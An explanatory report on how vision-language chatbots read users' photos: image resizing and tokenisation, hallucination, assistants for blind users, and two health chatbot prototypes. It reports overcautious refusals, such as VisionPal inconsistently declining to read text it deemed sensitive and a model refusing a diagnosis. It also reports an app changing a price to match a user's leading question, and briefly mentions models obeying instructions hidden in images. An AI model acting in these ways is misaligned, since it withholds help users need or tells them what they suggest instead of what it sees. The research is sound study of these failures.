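# Chatbots that read users' images: what vision adds, how it fails, and the risks in health settings

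## How a chatbot reads a picture that a user sends

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on VLMs, so a user can attach a photograph, a scanned letter or a screenshot and ask about it. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a VLM into a vision encoder that turns the picture into lists of numbers, a language model that handles most of the answering, and a mechanism that connects the two.

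Suppose someone has a rash on the forearm, photographs it with a phone and asks a chatbot what it might be. The photo is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. If its width covers about 20 centimetres of arm, a blister one millimetre across is about 20 pixels wide. Several steps that the user never sees determine whether any trace of that blister reaches the language model.

### From the upload to visual tokens

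The service usually shrinks the photo first, because it has more pixels than the vision encoder can handle. The arithmetic is easiest to follow on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). LLaVA-1.5 is old now, but newer models still go through much the same steps.

LLaVA-1.5 takes a square of 336 by 336 pixels. Software first pads the photo to a square and then resizes it, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The width falls from 4,000 pixels to 336, and the blister shrinks with it:

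20 × 336 / 4,000 = 1.68 pixels

At that size, the blister blends into the surrounding skin, and no later step can recover it from this copy of the photo.

The encoder then cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each one covers a block about 167 pixels wide in the original photo, or roughly 8 millimetres of arm. Because the photo was wider than it was tall, 144 of the patches contain only padding.

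The encoder converts each patch's raw colour values (14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers) into a new list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of all the others. For example, the new list for a patch at the edge of the rash includes some information about the redness next to it. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

The language model can't use these lists yet, because it represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers in a different format. A projection step converts them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the first LLaVA, which used a single learned matrix W for this step, so that H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is what the language model receives. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. The result is a sequence of visual tokens, units of encoded image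 that the language model handles much as it handles pieces of words. The rash photo, like every other photo, yields 576 visual tokens.

### More pixels and more tiles

Current services keep far more of the picture. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives a limit of 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 visual tokens for Claude 4.7 and later models, with one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Its GPT-6 Astra takes a photo at full size by default, and the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default limit of 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4. Google does not publish how many pixels those tokens cover, so *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) estimated the number by testing how small a printed code Gemini could still transcribe.

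These rules give the following results for the rash photo. The token counts for Claude and GPT-6 Astra assume one token per patch, and the Gemini width is Vohra and Xu's estimate.

| Model | Size at which the photo arrives | Visual tokens | Width of the 20-pixel blister |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 336 × 252, plus padding | 576 | 1.7 pixels |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 × 768 | 765 | 5 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | about 2,300 wide | 1,064 | 11 to 12 pixels |
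| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 4,740 | 11 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 4,000 × 3,000 | 11,750 | 20 pixels |

These are rules for the developer interface. An app that sits on top of it can shrink the photo further before sending it on.

Some models gain detail by tiling. Software cuts the picture into tiles that each fit the encoder, encodes them separately, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture so that the language model also has the overall scene. Liu and colleagues tried this early on with a variant of LLaVA-1.5. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes a set-up in which LLaVA-1.5's successor, LLaVA-NeXT, uses up to five groups of 576 tokens, or 2,880 in all. The InternVL family of open models allows up to twelve tiles, but *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that the grid depends mainly on the picture's shape. When the researchers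 raised the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70% of questions. In the Qwen-VL family, the token count instead rises with the pixel count, from about 37 tokens to about 15,000.

A large image can still produce few tokens. Google's open model Gemma 3 cuts an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches, then averages these down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

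How much does the extra detail help? Vohra and Xu put 601 questions about small objects in large photos to seven models. Sending up to nine tiles along with an overview raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. Oddly, tiles helped even where Claude had received the photo at full size, by 12 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5 for Sonnet 5.5. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) suggests a reason. Besides the loss from shrinking, it traces errors to the way the encoder cuts up an image and to diluted attention: in one test, blank space around an object drew the language model's processing away from it, although the object's own pixels had not changed. A close-up of the rash is therefore probably a better bet than a photo of the whole arm, even on a service that shrinks neither. (Neither team's evidence comes from skin photographs.)

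Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but incorrectly from the whole photo, most likely because the detail was lost before the model received the image. Claude and Gemini models both chose "not enough detail to tell" about half the time. But the Gemini models gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence on 43% to 48% of these questions, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. A confident answer about a small spot therefore doesn't show that the spot was visible in the image the model received.

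In *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on microscope, pathology and radiology images. Models trained and tested at full resolution scored higher than those trained and tested at low resolution. Scores rose from 72.3% to 79.1% on one microscopy task, but only from 61.0% to 61.5% on pathology slides. A mismatch between training and test resolution had a much larger effect. On a cell-classification task, a model trained at full resolution fell from 97.2% to 48.5% when the test images were shrunk. A developer who tunes a model on sharp clinical images and then uses it in an app that compresses uploads may therefore get much worse results than in testing.

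Nor does every error come from lost pixels. Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple law to 26 open models:

L = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

Here L is the share of wrong answers, N the size of the language model and R the number of visual tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and e is the error that remains however large N and R become. Across all the model sizes and resolutions tested, accuracy averaged below 20% on about three in ten questions. These were older models of at most 72 billion parameters, and current ones surely answer more of them. Still, increasing the resolution won't help when a model misinterprets a rash that is already clear in the picture.

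### From visual tokens to an answer

Most VLMs place the visual tokens in the same sequence as the user's words. For Claude, the rash photo would be 4,740 tokens and "What is this rash?" a handful more. Some models keep the two apart. In MOSS-VL, which the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes, the language model consults the visual tokens in 12 of its 48 layers and they never enter the text sequence. Either way the model then writes its answer one token at a time, each time computing

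p(next token | visual tokens, conversation so far, answer so far)

and picking a likely continuation. The picture is only one of the things that make a continuation likely. Text about itchy forearm rashes often mentions small blisters, so "small fluid-filled blisters" may be a likely phrase even if the visual tokens hold nothing but a red smear.

An answer is grounded when it depends on what is in the image rather than on guesses from the text. A hallucination is a stated detail that the input does not support, such as a blister that is absent from the photo. An answer can be correct but ungrounded if the model guessed from the text and happened to be right. Researchers test for grounding with ablation, which removes one input or component and measures what changes. If the model describes a rash the same way when a blank square replaces the photo, the description did not depend on the photo.

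Ablation also shows when the model draws on the picture. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that attention (the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it computes the next) falls on the image mostly early in an answer, then shifts to the words already written. They could remove up to 59% of the prompt's tokens during generation with only a very small drop in performance. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) calls the same decline "visual forgetting", treats it as a fault, and reports that inserting the image again partway through immediately restores attention to it. The two findings may be compatible, because losing the image does much less harm if the model has already put the relevant details into words.

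### The picture in later turns

The same issue comes up when the conversation continues. For example, the first answer might mention redness and suggest eczema, and the user might then ask whether there were any blisters.

According to Anthropic, Claude keeps every image from earlier turns available, so the user need not attach the photo again. But the photo makes up a smaller share of the input as the conversation grows. Attention weights add up to one, as *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out, so a fixed set of visual tokens tends to receive less of the total unless the model concentrates on them more and more. If attention were spread evenly, 4,740 visual tokens would get 95% of it in a conversation of 5,000 tokens and under 10% in one of 50,000.

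Discarding visual tokens makes matters worse. Models cache intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them, and much research aims to save memory by deleting the entries that received little attention. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is safe. In the paper's example, a user sends a picture of a mug and a clock and first asks about the mug. The system deletes the entries for the clock, and two turns later the user asks the time.

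The researchers ran open models on 2,064 ten-turn conversations about pictures. With one simple method, which kept an eighth of the image entries, the added error rose from almost nothing at the first turn (0.008 on a scale of how improbable the correct answer is under the model) to 0.289 by the tenth. Without the image, the model could still give facts it had already stated, because they were in its earlier replies, but it could not reliably give others. In a small set of hand-inspected conversations, the most common failure was denying that something in the picture was there. For the rash, that would be a confident "no blisters". About a quarter of the conversations went slightly better with the whole image removed, because their later questions didn't need it, so an average score can hide the damage to the rest.

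Early mistakes also carry into later answers. In *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, with most of its visual tokens pruned, swaps the wording of two road signs in its first answer and repeats the error in its second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't describe this kind of pruning in their image guides, so these experiments are evidence about the technique, not about any particular chatbot. Attaching the photo again, or preferably a close-up, is still an easy precaution.

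### Three ways to build vision into a chatbot

In the design described so far, a single model takes in both the picture and the words. Shrinking and encoding the picture removes some detail, but the model can use whatever remains in the visual tokens for any question the user asks later.

In an older design, a separate model turns the photo into a caption or a label, and the language model receives only that text. For the rash, it might receive "eczema, 62%; contact dermatitis, 21%". It then has no information about the blister, the position of the rash on the arm, or the blur in the photo. A classifier also has to choose from the labels its developers gave it, even if the picture shows something else. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, do not count such systems as vision-language models because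 the systems never combine image and text in one representation.

The split design still has advantages. A classifier with a narrow job is easier to test, and Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that regulators have approved a growing number of AI tools for pathology, most of which cover a single disease group or type of tissue. The photo also doesn't have to go to the company that runs the language model.

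In the third design, several agents, each a model with its own task, share the work. One might question the user while another examines the photo and a third drafts the reply. If they exchange text, each handover can lose the same details that a caption loses, and an agent can pass its guess to the next as fact. The arrangement also allows a second look at the photo. Vohra and Xu tested a minimal version with two calls to the same model. The first call returns the region that matters for the question, and the second receives that region cut from the original photo, along with an overview. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 68% to 83%, using about 40% of the image tokens that nine tiles would need. However, the method depends on the first call picking the right region, and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned a usable one for only 87% of questions.

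### Where errors enter

An error in the final answer may have begun at any of six points, and they call for different remedies.

1. At capture, the user may take a blurred, badly lit or oddly framed photo. Anthropic warns of mistakes on low-quality or rotated images and on those under 200 pixels, and OpenAI adds panoramic and fisheye shots.
2. During upload, compression and resizing remove detail. Claude and OpenAI's models also receive no metadata, so the date of the photo is lost unless the user types it. Sometimes no image arrives at all, and the model may describe one regardless.
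3. In encoding, a small feature can vanish into its patch, or several patches can merge into one token.
4. In reasoning, the model may draw the wrong conclusion from adequate visual tokens, lean on the user's words instead, or obey an instruction that someone has hidden in the picture.
5. In wording, a weak guess can come out as a firm statement, or the reply can leave out the one alternative that needed urgent care.
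6. In reading the answer, the user may take a list of possible conditions for a diagnosis, or "probably harmless" for permission to wait.

A better camera does nothing for the last three, and a better model does little for the first two.

All six matter more when the question is about health. A user can usually look up a plant after a chatbot identifies it, but often can't check an answer about a rash without the appointment they hoped to avoid, and false reassurance can delay treatment. OpenAI says in its guide that its models are unsuitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans, and warns against using them for medical advice. Anthropic says Claude can analyse general medical images but not complex scans, and that it is not a substitute for a professional. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues add that the impressive clinical results so far come mostly from retrospective studies, many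 of them small, and that performance may well fall in prospective trials.

Sharing a photo also carries a greater privacy risk. A photo of a rash is a kind of health record, and it may also show a face, a tattoo or a bedroom. Whatever the company's storage rules, a person can't change the body shown in a leaked photo the way they can change a leaked password.

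## A visual assistant for blind and low-vision people

Apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI describe a photo aloud and answer questions about it. Blind users may need these answers much more than sighted users do, but they usually can't check a doubtful one by looking at the photo again. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a blind software professional says blind people stand to benefit most from generative AI tools but are also "probably least able to tell whether they're hallucinating".

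*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such an app makes mistakes in daily life. Thirteen blind people and seven with low vision, aged 19 to 75, used the app VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. All had used similar apps before. They took a photo, received a one-sentence description, asked questions if they wished, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone.

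In the 551 diary entries, people used the assistant for tasks such as identifying products, reading letters and medicine labels, and checking whether pomegranates looked ripe. A Paralympic athlete used it to check on her guide dog while she was on a treadmill.

VisionPal ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so its error rates are probably higher than a current model's. The kinds of error it made, and whether users could notice them, are more likely to be similar in current models.

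Researchers compared each description with its photo and gave it 3 points for no hallucinations, 2 for one, and 1 for two or more. The team had run a similar diary study with an older captioning tool, which could describe a photo but not discuss it.

| Average rating | Older captioning tool | VisionPal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions (out of 3) | 1.96 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.76 | 4.13 |
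| Trust (out of 4) | 2.43 | 3.07, converted from 3.76 out of 5 |

The improvement is large, but the accuracy scores aren't strictly comparable. The earlier study measured how closely a description matched what a human would say, whereas the new one counted only false details. A single sentence has few chances to include a false detail, and it lost no points for leaving something out.

### What a conversation adds to a caption

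Users went on to ask questions in 375 of the 551 entries (68%). A caption is based on a guess about what the person wants to know, and often no reasonable guess would be right. One man asked whether there was a patch of dirt next to the sidewalk. He had put old furniture out for donation, and bare dirt would mean that someone had collected it. Another participant, a sculptor, asked 65 questions, many of them about how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person.

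The 68% partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers kept descriptions short to encourage questions. But longer descriptions don't remove the need to ask. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, whose replies had a median length of 160 words per diary interaction. Users still followed up about nine times in ten, although the researchers had asked them to experiment with steering the app, which may have raised the rate. More than half objected that they couldn't send a question with the first photo and had to sit through a long description before asking.

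Conversation also has drawbacks. Some VisionPal users avoided it in public, where dictating a question felt awkward, and one compared getting all the information to "pulling teeth". Letting people ask their question as they take the photo would probably help with both problems.

### Which errors a user can notice

VisionPal was much less reliable at answering questions than at describing photos. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues judged that the photos contained enough information to answer 549 of the 626 questions. VisionPal answered 311 of these correctly (57%) and another 35 correctly but incompletely. It gave some false information in 122 answers (22%) and declined to answer 59 (11%). For the remaining 22, there was a technical fault or the reply was unrelated to the question.

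Part of the gap arises because a model writing a caption can mention whatever is easiest to recognise, while a question may be about the one detail that is hard to make out.

The assistant did worst on questions that involved reading text or graphics. Of 156 such questions, 54 got an answer containing something false and 64 got a correct or partly correct one, so nearly half of the answers it gave contained an error. The mistakes were small and plausible, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or 100 mg in place of 200 mg. It did better on questions about colour, shape or condition, answering 77% correctly.

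VisionPal also declined for the wrong reasons. It mostly declined because it classed text as sensitive, and it did so inconsistently. It read out one man's letter, including his salary, but refused to read similar details for another man. When text was illegible, it tended to give a confident answer instead of declining.

Users caught errors when other information contradicted the answer. One man found out during boarding that the app had misread his seat number. A friend saw mould on a cheese that VisionPal had described as mould-free. In the Be My AI study, a woman rejected "February 2024" as the expiry date on a bag of salad because she knew it couldn't be that old.

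A wrong dose can get past all of these checks. Both 100 mg and 200 mg sound reasonable, the label feels the same either way, and the person may discover the mistake only after taking the tablet.

High trust ratings are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Users gave low trust scores to only 6% of completed entries, although 22% of the answerable questions received false information. (One entry could contain several questions, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.) *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) reviews earlier research with a similar finding. When blind and low-vision people believed an object recogniser was right, they were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its correct ones. Users may also blame themselves for errors. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often attributed low-stakes errors to their own lighting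 or camera alignment.

Users can't reliably check an answer by questioning it either. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a user asked whether the tag said $69.99, and the app changed its answer. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had re-examined the image or just agreed with him.

### Newer models and live video

Newer models still invent details when they read prescriptions. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.2 on 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, three times each. All four fabricated content at every level of severity, and all scored 20 to 29 points lower on the medicine table than on the rest of the sheet. The most dangerous fabrications came mostly from gaps in the models' knowledge of drugs, not from misreading.

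Much of the difficulty in reading prescriptions comes from handwriting, but pharmacy labels are normally printed. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) tested a VLM small enough to run on a phone, together with better cropping of the text. The system recovered 100% of typed medications, up from 19%, and 20 of 45 handwritten ones, up from none. Models may therefore be close to reading print reliably when the photo is good. But blind users often can't take a good photo, and neither test measured how well the models read the photos they do take.

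Live video could help with that, since an assistant can correct the camera's aim before the user takes a photo. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of eight blind or low-vision people using ChatGPT's video mode. ChatGPT told one man to tilt a chocolate bar away from the light to reduce glare, and then read the label. It told another man it would let him know when the main label on a spice bottle came into view, but he turned the bottle all the way around and heard nothing. The system spoke only in response to a prompt, even though it told several participants that it could describe things continuously. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it.

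ChatGPT also asked blind users to confirm things by looking. *Sighted by Default* (2025) treats the assumption that users can see as a design fault. It compares an assistant built to avoid this assumption with existing products, including the live-video assistant Doubao.

Google launched Guided Vision, a more specialised tool, in October 2026. According to *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026), the tool describes the user's surroundings in real time and can tell them to pan right, tilt down or step back. Such a cue could have helped the man with the spice bottle if it had come while the label was facing the camera.

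### Nine behaviours and where to build them in

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that describing pictures well and assisting a blind person are different skills. They propose nine behaviours for an assistant:

1. Use neutral, factual language, such as "a slice of pepperoni pizza" without "delicious-looking".
2. Agree early on the level of detail, the vocabulary and any signals, such as the user touching an object.
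3. Find out the user's goal, restate it, and give the information that serves it.
4. Guide the camera with directions that a blind person can follow, for example turning a can slowly until a sound plays.
5. Attempt an answer about every relevant detail, with caveats, instead of leaving out whatever is uncertain.
6. Supplement the user's other senses, and adapt to the person's abilities and situation.
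7. Warn the user about private details in the picture and help to keep them out of the frame.
8. State how confident an answer is and what limits it.
9. Hand over to a better source when the assistant lacks the expertise.

Seven of the nine behaviours draw at least partly on the diaries and interviews. The other two, on privacy and handing over, come from earlier research. The list is a proposal, because the researchers didn't build and test an assistant with all nine behaviours.

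They name three places to introduce the behaviours. Developers can include examples of successful help from both AI and sighted assistants in training, with blind users' explanations of why it worked. An app developer can use the system instructions to describe the behaviours and give context about the user. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents a related method that uses blind people's past questions to anticipate what they will want from a new photo. The interface can give users controls over things such as length and privacy.

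The easiest first step is to improve the instructions. VisionPal's prompt included little beyond a request for one useful sentence and gave no guidance on follow-up answers, so the study doesn't show how well GPT-4o could have done with better instructions. But an instruction to admit uncertainty won't help much if the model has misread 200 as 100 and has no sign of the error. Fixing that probably requires training. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings currently rewards plausible answers over admissions of doubt, although their study couldn't test this.

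### Reading a medicine label from a bad photo

Suppose a blind woman has two identical pill bottles, one with 100 mg tablets and one with 200 mg. She photographs the first. Half the label curves out of view and glare covers part of the rest, so only the drug's name and "00 mg" are legible.

A good assistant first asks what she wants to know, because a label also carries directions, warnings and an expiry date. It then tells her that it can read the name but not the first digit of the strength, and asks her to keep the phone still, tilt the bottle away from the lamp, then turn it slowly to the left. A closer shot also reduces the detail lost to resizing. Be My AI's advice, such as making sure the room was well lit, was often too general to help.

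In the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, sending more photos resolved 66% of the cases in which information was missing or unreadable. Bottles are hard to photograph, however, and one woman tried many angles and distances without getting a clear picture.

Once the label is legible, the assistant should read the name, strength and directions word for word. She can then take a second photo and ask again what the strength is. That is a better check than asking "Does it say 200?", which invites the model to agree.

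If the digit stays hidden, the assistant should decline to give the strength and not guess a common dose. It can still read her the medicine's name. It also shouldn't refuse to read the whole label on privacy grounds, since the label is hers. She should ask a pharmacist whether to take one tablet or two.

An offline app for rural Bangladesh follows a similarly cautious rule. It checks prescriptions for drug interactions and never displays "Good to go" if even one line is unreadable. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) reports that the app still made a serious mistake when it accepted a syrup called Napa as morphine. The rule doesn't protect against lines that the software misreads with confidence.

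A person should therefore take over if retakes fail, if two readings disagree, or if she is about to take a tablet based on an answer she can't check. That could be a pharmacist, a friend, or a sighted assistant on a video call through Be My Eyes or Aira. The helper should see the label before hearing the AI's guess. In the Bangladeshi study, the app suggested "Relaxo" for a line that read "Rolac 25", and the author checking its suggestions confirmed the wrong drug. Once someone has identified the bottles, she can put a rubber band around the 200 mg one so she doesn't have to ask again until the next refill.

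### The case for accepting imperfect answers

Human help isn't always available, which is the best argument for tolerating an assistant that makes mistakes. Chang and colleagues note that a professional service such as Aira can cost $65 a month, that volunteers may not be free, and that showing a stranger one's home raises privacy concerns. Asking family or friends has drawbacks too, especially for something as personal as a pregnancy test. A flawed answer can still be useful. One VisionPal user got an inaccurate description of the buttons above his plane seat, but it helped him start to make sense of them, and he thought such access could be "really life-changing".

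Autonomy is another argument for sharing uncertain guesses. A sighted person can glance at a blurry label and decide how far to trust it, but an assistant that withholds its best guess makes that decision for the blind user. Some participants in the diary study said they would rather have an estimate with caveats.

These arguments are convincing when a mistake does little harm or is soon noticed, which covers most of what people did with VisionPal. They are much weaker when the user needs to know a medicine's strength. If she hears a confident "100 mg", she has no reason to call the pharmacy, as she could if she knew that the assistant couldn't read the dose. She also can't weigh a risk that the assistant hasn't disclosed. The assistant respects her choice better by reading her the name and saying that the first digit of the strength is illegible than by guessing or refusing to read the label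 at all.

*More Than Just Access* (2026) cites research in which many blind users turn to AI mainly for small, frequent requests they once made to people close to them, and keep high-stakes tasks for a human they trust. Two of the Be My AI participants left medication to sighted helpers.

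## Two health chatbots built in different ways: a diet adviser and a scan reader

Purrfessor gives diet advice from photos of food, and RoboDoc reads chest X-rays and retinal scans. Both are research prototypes with a chat window and an upload button. Purrfessor uses one vision-language model for everything, whereas RoboDoc passes the scan to a separate classifier and uses a language model to put the result into words.

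### Purrfessor, a general model with extra training on food

*A Fine-Tuned Multimodal AI Chatbot for Dietary Health and Nutrition, Purrfessor* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot made by fine-tuning LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a narrower task. The examples came from a US Department of Agriculture nutrition database, 3,000 items from a set of food pictures paired with recipes, and 500 food photos from Google Images. GPT-4o wrote a caption and a sample exchange for each of the 500 photos, and people corrected the results.

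The team lacked the hardware to retrain the whole model, so they used Low-Rank Adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of weights. At first the model answered every question with cooking instructions. To correct this, the team added the 500 photos, found with searches such as "produce in fridge".

Users talk to a cartoon cat with glasses and a bow tie. Suggested prompts above the text box help them start, such as a question about what healthy meals they could make from what is in their fridge. A full answer takes 10 to 12 seconds.

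The researchers tested Purrfessor on 100 new photos. When they asked it to list every food, its answers scored 0.84 for similarity in meaning to human-written lists, compared with 0.80 for the original LLaVA. For ordinary recipe requests they report 0.90, but that average leaves out about a third of the ingredients Purrfessor named, which matched nothing on the human list.

GPT-4.1 rated Purrfessor's recipes 8.35 out of 10 overall, compared with 7.66 for the original model's. It gave Purrfessor's recipes only 6.72 for correctness. Human raters, one of them an author, gave Purrfessor's answers 8.71 for correctness. But 56% of the answers contained a hallucination, often a common ingredient or seasoning that wasn't visible in the photo, and only 36% had no detectable error. None of these tests compared Purrfessor's nutrition figures with a weighed meal.

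In an earlier preprint, *Purrfessor* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), 51 students each talked to one of six chatbots for 15 minutes. Students found Purrfessor more caring and more interesting than a GPT-4 chatbot without the cat. But the original LLaVA did about as well when it had the cat, so the food training probably wasn't the reason. These results also need caution because the preprint gives both ratings a mean of 4.97 and a standard deviation of 1.33 on five-point scales, which is mathematically impossible. Students' intention to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the chatbots. In separate interviews with eight users, one complained that Purrfessor ignored earlier questions when answering a follow-up.

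### RoboDoc, a classifier behind a language model

Pires (2025), in *Development of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence–Based Web Application for Medical Consultations*, built RoboDoc mostly from existing tools. It handles a scan in four steps:

1. The user uploads the scan.
2. An OpenAI model chooses a classifier through function calling. The developer supplies a list of available programs, and the model returns the name of the one to run and the inputs it needs.
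3. The classifier returns a label. For X-rays the choices are normal, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia. For retinal scans they are normal and three eye conditions, including diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina.
4. A language model turns the label into a reply and can book an appointment, although the booking function is only a placeholder.

RoboDoc can also work from text alone. If a woman types her age, body mass index and blood sugar results, the language model extracts the numbers and passes them to a program that predicts diabetes. The text and image paths don't share information, so a cough described in the chat has no effect on how RoboDoc classifies an X-ray.

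RoboDoc also includes an OpenAI vision model. In *Author's Response to Peer Reviews*, Pires (2025) says the language models "read images with an image description". That description probably helps RoboDoc tell an X-ray from a retinal scan, but the classifier makes the diagnosis.

The main results table has one row for each of seven conditions. The classifier's label was correct in every row, but the appointment was wrong in two. In one of them, RoboDoc marked a viral pneumonia as urgent when it wasn't. Pires adds that the X-ray classifier tends to label normal lungs as pneumonia. No doctors or patients tested the system, and Pires took it offline because every conversation cost money.

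### What each design makes easier

Purrfessor is better suited to open questions, such as what is in the fridge and whether it would make a low-fat dinner. RoboDoc can explain what pneumonia is, but it can't point to the part of the X-ray that led to the label.

RoboDoc's errors should be much easier to measure than Purrfessor's. A tester can run a thousand normal X-rays through the classifier and count how many come back as pneumonia. A recipe has no single correct version, so Purrfessor's evaluation used similarity scores, an AI judge and human raters, and the results are still hard to reconcile. However, testing RoboDoc's classifier alone isn't enough, since both appointment errors occurred after it had produced the right label.

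An unexpected image is a bigger problem for RoboDoc than for Purrfessor. RoboDoc's X-ray classifier would still label a retinal scan as normal or pneumonia, so Pires relies on the function-calling step to keep scans from reaching the wrong classifier. Purrfessor can respond in words, and in the preprint's tests it often replied sensibly, for example with "This image does not appear to contain food."

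Updating one part is simpler in RoboDoc than in Purrfessor. Pires can retrain a classifier, even with new labels, and the app uses the new version automatically. But a faulty update would reach users just as quickly. Changing the language model can also cause failures. One OpenAI model refused to give a diagnosis even with a classifier available, and another sent the diabetes program empty values when it should have asked the user for them. With Purrfessor, any new training can change answers that were fine before, so developers have to test everything again.

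Neither system conveys uncertainty well. RoboDoc could show users the score that a classifier normally produces for each label, but they may mistake these scores for the probability of disease. Pires hopes that a chatbot will prevent this by interpreting the output for them, but the chatbot could also present a label that scored only slightly higher than the others as a firm diagnosis. Purrfessor has no comparable score, although asking it to name only foods it was confident about raised its similarity score slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87.

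### How a wrong result reaches the user

Suppose someone with healthy lungs uploads an X-ray to RoboDoc. The classifier labels it viral pneumonia, and the language model, working only from that label, writes a clear explanation of the disease. RoboDoc then books an urgent appointment. Pires observed both kinds of mistake, though not in the same conversation. To the user, the booking seems to confirm the diagnosis, but both are based on the same wrong label. In an earlier chatbot of the same design, which identified snakes, the language model wrote a whole argument for a wrong prediction.

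Suppose someone on a low-salt diet sends Purrfessor a photo of plain steamed vegetables and asks whether the dish is suitable. The model adds soy sauce to the ingredients, perhaps because many similar recipes contain it, and advises against the meal. If the answer lists the ingredients, a user who cooked the vegetables can spot the mistake, but someone eating in a restaurant probably can't. Missing a salty sauce that is in the dish is a worse error, because the meal could then seem safe.

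A developer could find RoboDoc's mistake by checking the classifier's label. Purrfessor has no separate label to check. Lu and colleagues also didn't add a step to verify ingredients or enforce medical rules, because they thought it might make the recipes less flexible and creative.

### Why a photo can't settle what a meal contains

Guessing at unseen ingredients can improve a calorie estimate, as long as the user can tell what was guessed. *Open-KNEAD* (2026) presents a system that deliberately adds the hidden ingredients a recognised dish usually contains, such as cooking oil. The system also links each food to a database entry, so that someone can check how it arrived at the total.

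Some guessing is unavoidable. A tablespoon of oil adds about 120 kilocalories and may leave only a slight shine. Whole and skimmed milk look almost the same in a glass. Depth is also hard to judge. From above, rice four centimetres deep in a straight-sided bowl looks much like rice two centimetres deep, but it contains twice the carbohydrate.

In an example from *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.1 correctly identified a plate of sweet and sour pork but estimated its carbohydrate at about 30 grams, based on the visible batter and fruit. The dish contained over 80 grams, largely because of sugar in the transparent glaze. The model then told a diabetic user that a moderate portion was fine, where a dietitian would have advised avoiding the dish.

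### Calorie errors in current models

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (Li, 2026) tested eight current models on 802 meals from a feeding trial in Perth, Australia. Staff had weighed every item before and after the meal. Each model estimated what the person had eaten, first from a photo taken before the meal and then from photos taken before and after.

In the table, the meal error is the average size of the calorie error as a share of the average meal. The last two columns give the range that should contain about 95% of the errors for a whole day's food, using both photos.

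| Model | Meal error, one photo | Meal error, both photos | Daily calorie error | Daily carbohydrate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.7% | 24.9% | −53% to +29% | −40% to +43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.2% | 21.8% | −41% to +40% | −33% to +62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.1% | 20.5% | −25% to +49% | −24% to +75% |
| GPT-6 luna | 23.9% | 21.0% | −38% to +30% | −31% to +55% |
| GPT-6.1 sol | 26.9% | 19.5% | −31% to +38% | −26% to +58% |
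| GPT-6 astra | 27.6% | 19.0% | −27% to +42% | −23% to +64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.9% | 16.7% | −28% to +27% | −25% to +47% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.9% | 18.2% | −25% to +34% | −29% to +51% |

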